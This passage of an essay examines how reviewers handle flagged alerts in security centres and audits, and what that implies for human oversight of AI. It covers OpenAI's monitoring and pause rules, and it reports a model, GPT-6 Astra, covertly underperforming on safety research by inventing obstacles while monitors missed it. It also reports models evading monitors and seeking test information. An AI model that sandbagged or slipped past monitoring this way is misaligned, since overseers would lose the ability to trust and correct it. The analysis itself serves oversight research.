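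Judging by the investigation records, the common designs seem to have done so badly because an agent would search for related activity, find nothing, and conclude that the alert was harmless, although it might have searched in the wrong place. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. In one design, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

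AIDA divides the work among three agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second looks for weaknesses in the proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The instructions treat a search that finds nothing as a gap in the evidence and require a more complete investigation to close an alert than to escalate it.

The extra agents seem to have contributed less to catching attacks than this description suggests. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone and the full team each missed four, but the team had one false alert instead of five. In the main test, the third agent overruled the first 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert. The reduction in missed attacks therefore probably comes from how the first agent investigates, which a firm could copy with about a fifth of the computing.

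The test was also narrower than 1,247 alerts might suggest. Two rules about failed requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, whereas AIDA missed seven and raised 12. Nobody could have known this beforehand, but ranking alerts by severity alone was almost perfect on one of Uetz and colleagues' datasets, which came from the same simulated company. Tsegai and colleagues did not compare AIDA with a simple ranking.

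AIDA's misses included one of the two alerts from an attempt to gain administrator rights, a much more serious step than the web scanning behind most of the attack alerts. But it also did well in a second simulated company with different attacks, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may miss fewer.

### How filtering changes what people see

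Before filtering, 18% of the alerts in the main test came from attacks. Of the 230 that AIDA would have sent to analysts, 95% came from attacks. An analyst who usually closes alerts would have to get used to escalating nearly all of them, and could be right 95% of the time by escalating every one without reading it. The danger would shift from ignoring the software to approving whatever it sends, which is automation bias.

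If attacks were rarer, the same agent would send her a very different mix of alerts. Suppose a centre has 10,000 alerts, of which 10 come from attacks, and AIDA makes errors at the same rates as before. It would send analysts about 10 attack alerts and 117 false ones. They would read 127 alerts instead of 10,000, but 92% of those would be false. A firm therefore can't tell from an agent's error rates alone whether its staff will become too trusting or too dismissive.

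The alerts would also change from raw data to written arguments that each case is suspicious, and analysts would see few of the ordinary cases that teach people what harmless activity looks like. Tsegai and colleagues did not test analysts, so these effects on people are predictions from the earlier research on automation bias and rare targets.

The seven missed attack alerts were among 1,017 that AIDA had closed. A person reading those at random would find about one for every 145 alerts read. Most firms would never check the alerts closed by such a system or by their human reviewers.

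### Counting what reviewers dismissed

A firm usually learns whether an escalated alert was genuine, but seldom whether a dismissed one was. From its own records, it can therefore calculate what share of escalated alerts were genuine (precision), but not what share of genuine alerts its reviewers escalated (sensitivity). Software that learns from past decisions makes this problem worse if it treats every dismissed alert as harmless.

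The remedy is to reopen some dismissed alerts at random and investigate them thoroughly. Suppose reviewers dismissed 10,000 alerts last year. The firm re-examines 500 of them and finds five true cases, or 1%:

estimated missed cases = (5 ÷ 500) × 10,000 = 100

Because this estimate is based on only five cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 30 missed cases to about 230. If the reviewers had correctly escalated 300 true cases in the same year, their estimated sensitivity would be 300 ÷ 400, or 75%, with a plausible range of 57% to 91%.

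Dismissing the alerts may have been reasonable even if 100 true cases were missed. At $200 a check, investigating all 10,000 alerts would cost $2 million, while 100 cases at $10,000 each are worth $1 million. If the true number were 230, the cases would be worth $2.3 million and the firm should have investigated. The sample is too small to show which is right. If the firm re-examined 2,000 alerts and found 20 true cases, the interval would narrow to between about 60 and 155, and the dismissals would look justified on average. Some recognisable group of alerts might still have been worth checking.

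The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer is always right. If she catches only 80% of true cases, the estimate rises from 100 to 125. She may be less careful if she knows that a colleague has already closed the case, so it would be sensible to mix the reopened alerts with new ones. The reopened alerts also have to be chosen at random. A manager who reopens the cases that look most suspicious may find more fraud, but she cannot use the results to estimate how much fraud was missed across all the closed alerts.

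Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, used public fraud data to simulate random checks on payments that software approves automatically. On one day, the system could draw on 6,643 past checks, of which 85 (1.3%) were fraud. After allowing for chance, the upper estimate was 1.9%, below the 2% limit, so the system could go on approving low-scoring payments. Of that day's 3,267 payments, staff would have reviewed 490 uncertain ones and checked another 308 at random from those the software had approved.

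Randomly checking more payments can reduce the total review work. In the same data, checking 5% of payments left people reviewing 27.0% of all payments, because the evidence supported less automation. Checking 10% reduced that share to 23.2%, but checking 30% raised it to 37.6% because the checks themselves took up staff time.

Past checks also go out of date. In Deng's example, they were 15 days old on average. The system had to wait three days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, but most of the age came from pooling checks from many earlier days to get a large enough sample. Deng proves that no number of old checks can guarantee today's fraud rate without some assumption about how fast it can change. Allowing for a rise of 0.05 percentage points a day cut the share of payments that the system could safely automate from 84.4% to 5.4%.

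### Planted cases

A firm can also measure sensitivity by planting realistic fraud cases in the review queue. If reviewers catch 24 of 30, their sensitivity for cases of that kind is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. This takes far fewer checks than reopening dismissed alerts, because every planted case is fraud. The firm also gets the result the same day, without waiting for a customer to dispute a payment.

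Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, used staged attacks because real ones were too rare. Working with a commercial security centre in the Netherlands, they mixed 22 alerts from ten staged attacks with 178 from a real customer's network. They changed the addresses in the staged attacks to match the customer's network, so that analysts could not easily tell which alerts came from them. They also fed the attacks in as network traffic instead of writing the alerts by hand. A firm that feeds in attacks this way can also learn which ones its software fails to flag.

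Planted cases could also help sustain attention. People tend to miss rare targets, and planting makes them less rare. In the earlier ledger example, 90 of the looser setting's 2,088 alerts, or 4.3%, were genuine. Planting 132 cases would raise the share of genuine or planted cases to 10%. Telling reviewers afterwards which cases they missed would give them feedback that their ordinary work lacks and show them what a true case looks like.

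That argument is plausible, but neither Kersten and colleagues nor Rosso and colleagues compared reviewers who regularly received planted cases with reviewers who did not. Both used planted attacks to measure performance. Planting cases might even lead reviewers to put less effort into real alerts, if they learn to recognise the fakes and save their effort for them.

Planting cases also has drawbacks. At $200 a check, those 132 cases would use $26,400 of reviewers' time without catching any real misstatement. An audit firm would have to reveal a planted entry before the senior asked the client about it, and a bank would have to do the same before anyone reported a customer who did not exist. Planted cases can test only for frauds that someone has thought of. Reopening dismissed alerts can turn up new kinds, so the two methods work best together.

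### Structured steps for investigating

Kersten and colleagues also tested whether a set procedure improves decisions. With three senior analysts, they drew up 13 steps in four stages. The analyst first considers how specific the rule is and whether the alert is within the customer's scope. She then looks for related alerts, examines the logs and the affected computer, and finally looks for evidence that an attack succeeded. The procedure specifies what she checks, but she still makes the decision herself.

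Ten junior analysts each judged 80 of the 200 alerts. Five followed the procedure and five worked as usual. A more senior analyst had independently judged 50 of the alerts, including all the planted ones, and those judgments served as the standard.

| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts worth escalating, judged correctly | 39 of 44 (88.6%) | 29 of 44 (65.9%) |
| Harmless alerts, judged correctly | 53 of 56 (94.6%) | 53 of 56 (94.6%) |
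| All alerts escalated | 67 of 400 | 47 of 400 |

The procedure seems to have helped analysts catch more attacks without raising more false alarms, at least among the alerts with a standard answer. It is one of the few remedies with a measured improvement in people's decisions.

The analysts' notes suggest how the procedure worked. Those without it often closed an alert after checking one thing. One dismissed a genuine attack because the connection contained only 10 packets and the analyst thought anything below 50 was safe, a limit that the centre associated with a different kind of attack. Two others dismissed an alert based on a JA3 hash, a kind of fingerprint for encrypted connections, because such alerts had so often been false. An analyst following the procedure had the same doubts, remarking that "JA3 is never interesting for us", but found related evidence and escalated the alert.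 In this small but direct example, a procedure overcame the distrust that false alerts create.

The experiment was not randomised, however. The first five interns to join the centre used the procedure and the next five did not. The first group also received extra training and had to record a judgment at each step, and either could have made them more careful. Two interns in the second group accounted for nine of its 15 misses. Comparing the ten interns' overall scores, instead of treating each decision as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

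Kersten and colleagues did not measure time either. If the procedure doubled the time per alert, a busy team might catch fewer attacks overall, because it would never reach some of them. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues later built the steps into the centre's software and tested it with four analysts on 36 investigations (*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, 2025). Analysts using it gathered all the relevant information about real attacks in fewer actions. This result is encouraging, but it only describes how they searched, and the trial was very small.

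### More autonomy for auditors

Some researchers think the list of steps auditors often have is part of the problem. In the University of Mississippi's *Empowering Auditors* (2025), Nielson, one of four researchers who studied this, describes auditors who notice something odd but don't feel they have the authority to depart from the plan.

The University of Georgia's *Empowered auditors make for more efficient audits* describes a study in which 144 auditors, with an average of three years' experience, examined the accounts of a real company that the SEC had identified as committing fraud. Those who felt more empowered flagged more anomalies and were more likely to find the fraud, without spending longer on the work. That should reassure managers who fear that junior staff will take longer if given more freedom.

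But the researchers measured empowerment with a questionnaire instead of assigning it at random. More capable auditors may feel freer to depart from the plan because they know what to do instead. Auditors also answered the questionnaire during the task, so those who had already found something suspicious may have felt more empowered as a result.

The evidence on what managers can do is somewhat better. According to the abstract of *Empowering Auditors to Pursue Fraud during Evidence Evaluation*, a 2022 version of the study, support from a supervisor made auditors feel more empowered, but a special charge code that let them book time to unplanned work did not. In an earlier version, Austin, Carpenter and colleagues combined the two interventions. Auditors who received both recognised more evidence of fraud when it was present, and were no more likely to do extra work when it was absent.

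These results suggest that the supervisor's support mattered more than the code for extra hours. An auditor may reasonably doubt that the code will protect her if her manager still dislikes the overrun. However, the abstracts give no effect sizes, and the later one reports how the interventions affected auditors' feelings, not directly how they affected the fraud auditors found.

Giving auditors autonomy is consistent with giving security analysts structured steps, because the analysts' steps differ from those in an audit plan. An audit plan usually lists tests to perform, so an auditor can complete every one and still leave an odd entry unexplained. The security centre's procedure lists questions to answer before closing an alert, and analysts can choose how to answer them. An audit firm could use the same kind of list for flagged entries, but its seniors would still need their manager's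 support to spend the time needed to answer the questions.

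## What does the evidence mean for human oversight of AI?

Laws and AI companies often rely on a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an automated system's output before it takes effect. That person faces much the same pressures as an auditor with a long list of flagged entries, most of them harmless. Rules on human review cover the reviewer's powers and duties in some detail, but mostly leave it to employers to manage these pressures.

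### What the European Union's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that score people's creditworthiness or help to select job applicants. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The current wording, including amendments up to 27 July 2026, is in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

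Article 14 also requires the builder to enable reviewers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only cognitive bias the law mentions, and they find no explanation for the choice in its drafting history. The choice matters for alerts because reviewers can also err by dismissing them too readily. Article 14 doesn't warn about this, although it gives reviewers the power to disregard the system, which a tired analyst uses when she closes a genuine alert.

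Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to be effective and to suit the system's risks, so a person's presence isn't enough. But it doesn't mention false alerts or reviewers' time and incentives, and it doesn't require anyone to measure how many bad outputs reviewers catch. A regulator could reasonably argue that reviewers can't understand a system's limits without knowing what share of its alerts are false. But that is an interpretation, and a company might try to comply just by adding a slide about automation bias to its training.

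Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the law divides responsibility between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it. The evidence on alerts supports them. The builder controls the error rate and the interface, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour and what happens to her when she raises a false alarm. Article 14 does let the builder identify measures for the employer to carry out, which could include a maximum workload or regular tests of reviewers.

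The article is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. If both trust the same score, they will tend to make the same errors, and the second reviewer will add much less protection.

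None of this applies yet. The rules were due to cover high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, sets out both changes.

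Even then, most of the reviewers described so far will probably fall outside Article 14. The law's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say the entry also doesn't cover tools for detecting money laundering unless they help to assess creditworthiness. A tool that tests a client's journal entries doesn't obviously fit any of the eight areas in which the law lists high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting them.

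The draft states that a company can't escape the high-risk rules simply by adding a human reviewer, but some of its examples of exempt software rely on one. It exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also exempts software that summarises an official's conversation with an applicant, if the official was present and can check the summary.

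People who can check a summary do not always do so. In the experiment on inherited tests, auditors with prepared graphs opened the underlying figures less often than auditors without graphs. An official with a fluent summary and many people waiting may also look at the source less often, and the exemption would then depend on a check that seldom happens.

### What audit regulators require

American audit rules are more specific about what a reviewer must do with an alert. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) cover software that analyses a client's electronic records, but do not address AI specifically. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

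The regulator recognised that such software can return "dozens or even hundreds" of items from one test. Auditors must follow these up, but they can sometimes investigate similar items as a group. For example, if many customers' payments differ from their invoices only because exchange rates moved, the auditor may be able to deal with all the differences together, provided the contracts allow for this and the client has accounted for it properly. Unrelated items may need separate work.

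Several commenters on the proposal asked whether auditors had to test every flagged item or could test a sample. Some also asked whether testing every record and flagging nothing was enough evidence by itself. The PCAOB declined to answer either question in general because circumstances vary too much. It did warn that an auditor who has matched every invoice to a shipment may still need to examine documents from outside the company, such as purchase orders. That warning is a useful defence against accepting a clean result too readily.

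But the PCAOB left the amount of investigation to the auditor's judgment, and the new paragraphs set no rules for time budgets or for how a firm should treat a search that finds nothing. An inspector can check whether the audit senior recorded a good reason for closing each item, but can't tell from the file alone how often the senior would notice a real fraud.

The international rules leave a similar gap, because a firm can follow both the IAASB's revised fraud standard and its guidance and still give the senior too few hours. The standard sets out what auditors must do once the evidence points to fraud. The guidance, which is non-authoritative, advises against changing a tool's settings merely to reduce the work.

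### Staff who review flagged AI activity

AI companies monitor their own systems much as banks monitor accounts. OpenAI uses software to read the records of AI agents that write and run code for its staff, and sends suspicious cases to its safety and security teams. Over about five months, the software reviewed tens of millions of sessions. The news site LLMBase reported that it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the agents.

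That is about seven alerts a day, or fewer than one for every 10,000 sessions. Nine people at the American supercomputing centre described earlier faced nearly 14,000 a day. OpenAI's reviewers could probably read every alert carefully, so overload is less of a danger than unfamiliarity with serious cases. A reviewer might work for months without seeing a genuine case of the most serious type. The deliberate tests may help by giving reviewers some practice.

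OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that its staff had independently reported. This is encouraging, but the monitor's sensitivity is hard to judge without the number of staff reports. If there were 30, a monitor that caught only 88% of such cases could plausibly have flagged them all. Staff can also report only what they notice, so the comparison leaves out any misbehaviour that both they and the monitor missed.

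OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a stricter monitoring system. OpenAI had slowed its work after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which models working on a cybersecurity test tried to access information about the test. OpenAI says small detectors now inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

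If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detected something.

This rule reverses what usually happens in an audit. If an audit senior runs out of time, the flagged entry normally stays in the accounts, whereas at OpenAI an unresolved alert should stop the work. Stopping is sensible when missing a real breach would be very expensive. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a needless pause wastes $200,000 of computing and stopping a real breach is worth $100 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 500 alerts is real. The threshold will be low whenever a breach costs far more than a pause.

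The rule still depends on people, because OpenAI expects the teams to carry out the pause. One of those teams consists of researchers, who may lose a day's work to a false alert and so have a reason to find an innocent explanation quickly. OpenAI doesn't say how it treats staff who pause an important experiment over a false alert. If managers judge them the way audit supervisors judge auditors whose investigations find nothing, staff could gradually come to accept plausible explanations, even though the rule requires conclusive ones.

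The August account doesn't include the number of alerts or the share that were false, so an outsider can't tell how often the teams face this choice. It includes a figure for the automated part's computing, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, but no equivalent figure for staff time.

### Users who approve an agent's requests

Many agents also ask the user's permission before they do something risky, such as deleting files or sending an email. The user is then both the reviewer and the person waiting for the work. Ignoring a request is safe because the agent waits for an answer, but the work won't get finished unless the user keeps approving requests.

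Suppose one in 500 of an agent's requests would do harm. A user who approves everything will be right 99.8% of the time. If she takes 20 seconds to check each request properly, she will spend nearly three hours on checks for each harmful request she finds. That would be a waste of time if the harm were a deleted folder with a backup, but well worth it if the agent were about to send a client's records to the wrong person.

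A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, like a high dismissal rate among auditors. The remedy is also similar. If an agent asks for approval only when an action could do serious harm, it will interrupt its user less often, and each request will deserve more attention.

An AI agent often supplies the explanation for its own request. Under PCAOB standards, asking a client's managers about a transaction doesn't by itself give an auditor enough evidence to support a conclusion about it. An equivalent rule for agents would require the reviewer to look at the command, file or recipient, and not only at the agent's account of it.

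### How overseeing AI differs from auditing

The three reviewers compare as follows.

| | Auditor with flagged entries | AI company's reviewer | User approving requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rare is a real problem? | Usually rare, but it varies by client and tool | Very rare among sessions, but the genuine share of alerts is uncertain | Depends on the task and how often the agent asks |
| What does she learn afterwards? | Often the truth about entries she investigates, but little about those she dismisses | What the system did, from its records, but not always why | Visible mistakes, but perhaps not hidden ones |
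| What does stopping cost? | Hours and the client's goodwill | Idle computing and delayed research | Her own time |
| Who takes the blame for a miss? | The audit firm and its staff | The company, and perhaps the reviewer | Often the user, because she agreed |
| Can the thing she reviews adapt? | Yes, if a dishonest manager learns what auditors look for | Yes, as training changes the model | Yes, when a new model replaces the old one |

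People who review AI systems have a clear advantage over auditors in how quickly they can get evidence. An auditor may need weeks to obtain a document from a client, while an AI company can read a complete record of a session immediately. Reviewers can use that record to settle whether an agent opened a forbidden file. It is less helpful when the problem is something the system could have done but didn't.

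OpenAI reported a problem of that kind in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model was doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and 16% in the capability tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

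A reviewer reading one task at a time would also struggle to see the difference. The model failed 90% of the items described as safety research and 84% of the others, so a single failure was only 1.07 times as likely under the safety description, which is almost no evidence. Researchers would need about 490 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, assuming independent results. Careful reading can still catch a strange excuse, as it did for OpenAI's staff, but measuring the problem requires comparing results across many tasks.

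OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. The company thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. This makes the behaviour less sinister than sabotage, but the reviewer still needs to know whether the model tried.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no such gap, and in Astra the gap grew during training for reasons OpenAI couldn't identify. A team that had tested its monitoring thoroughly on Sol could have been wrong about Astra a few months later. Deng found that old checks can't guarantee today's fraud rate, because payment fraud also changes over time. AI systems may change more abruptly, when a new model is introduced.

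### How much protection does monitoring provide?

The companies themselves are cautious about their monitors. Transformer reported that when OpenAI released Astra, the company acknowledged it would probably not catch the model covertly underperforming. OpenAI regards training the model to behave well as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It also found that its monitors were less reliable when researchers instructed Astra to evade them, although the model was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

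According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that models may understand how they are being monitored better than researchers believe. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Tests of the model's reviewers are less affected. A company can still put the record of a known bad session into the review queue and see whether staff catch it, because the model plays no part in that test.

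METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's evidence in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

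An auditor might similarly conclude that a client's accounts were sound because nobody there knew how to falsify them. That would be a reason to trust this year's accounts, but it would be little evidence that the client's controls worked, and it would no longer apply once the client hired someone who knew how. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside reviewers who rely on published material may therefore be too optimistic.

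### Does human review work, or does it mainly assign responsibility?

Supporters of human review can point out that a reviewer doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) presents a simple model of a security centre in which software acts automatically on any alert that nobody reviews. In its example, 2% of events are attacks, and the software flags 98.4% of the attacks and 14.3% of the harmless events. Reviewers confirm 90% of the genuine alerts they see and 5% of the false ones.

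Aljumaily and colleagues emphasise that reviewing every alert reduces detection, because reviewers wrongly dismiss some attacks that the software would have stopped, but their figures also show what the reviewers achieve. The table applies the model to 10,000 events, 200 of them attacks. The last row replaces the accurate reviewers with ones who perform as the card-fraud analysts in the second experiment did without a score (48.6% sensitivity and an 18.7% false positive rate).

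| | Attacks stopped | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts on every alert | 197 | about 1,400 |
| Accurate reviewers check every alert | 177 | 70 |
| Reviewers like the card-fraud analysts check every alert | 96 | about 260 |

The accurate reviewers let through 20 more attacks but prevent about 1,330 mistaken actions. Ignoring their wages, they are worth having unless a missed attack costs nearly 70 times as much as a mistaken action. For the less accurate reviewers, that limit falls to about 11 times. Whether human review helps can therefore depend on how accurate the reviewers are, which few employers measure and the rules described above don't require them to measure.

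The model's figures are illustrative, and the paper's advice to review some but not all alerts doesn't quite follow from the model. In the model, reviewers see a random selection of alerts, so each extra review has the same expected costs and benefits as the last. With fixed costs, the best policy is therefore to review either as many alerts as the staff can handle or none. Reviewing only some makes more sense if the team can choose the alerts on which human judgment helps most.

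What happens to unreviewed alerts matters even more. If the software takes no action without a person, as in an audit, all 200 attacks would succeed without reviewers. Even the less accurate reviewers would stop 96 of them. People who argue about whether humans add anything often leave out this default, although it can reverse the answer.

People also contribute knowledge that the software lacks, such as a customer's recent purchase of another company. OpenAI's staff noticed invented obstacles from Astra that the monitors mostly missed. The trials of a set procedure for security analysts and a short instruction for experienced auditors suggest that reviewers can also improve.

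The case against human review is that it often gives an organisation someone to blame without making its decisions much better. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once a person is checking it. If a rule requires a reviewer but nobody measures what she catches, the employer can comply with a rushed reviewer, who costs less than a careful one. A software company's approval button can also shift blame, by making a harmful action look like the user's decision.

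The best reply to this objection is that responsibility can improve review. In the survey by Hardies and colleagues, auditors who felt more accountable also reported acting more skeptically. But a reviewer needs enough time and authority to use that responsibility well. Without them, she may try to protect herself, as some anti-money-laundering staff do when they report cases they privately doubt. The outcome effect, described earlier, makes such self-protection more likely.

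A rule could deal with much of this by requiring organisations to test their reviewers with planted cases and to re-examine a random sample of the alerts they dismissed. Neither Article 14 nor the PCAOB's amendments requires such tests. A regulator could add them without deciding how long a check should take or how staff should be paid, since an employer whose reviewers missed half of the planted cases would have to find out why. But the regulator would have to insist on realistic cases, because an employer that chose its own could make its reviewers look good by planting easy ones.
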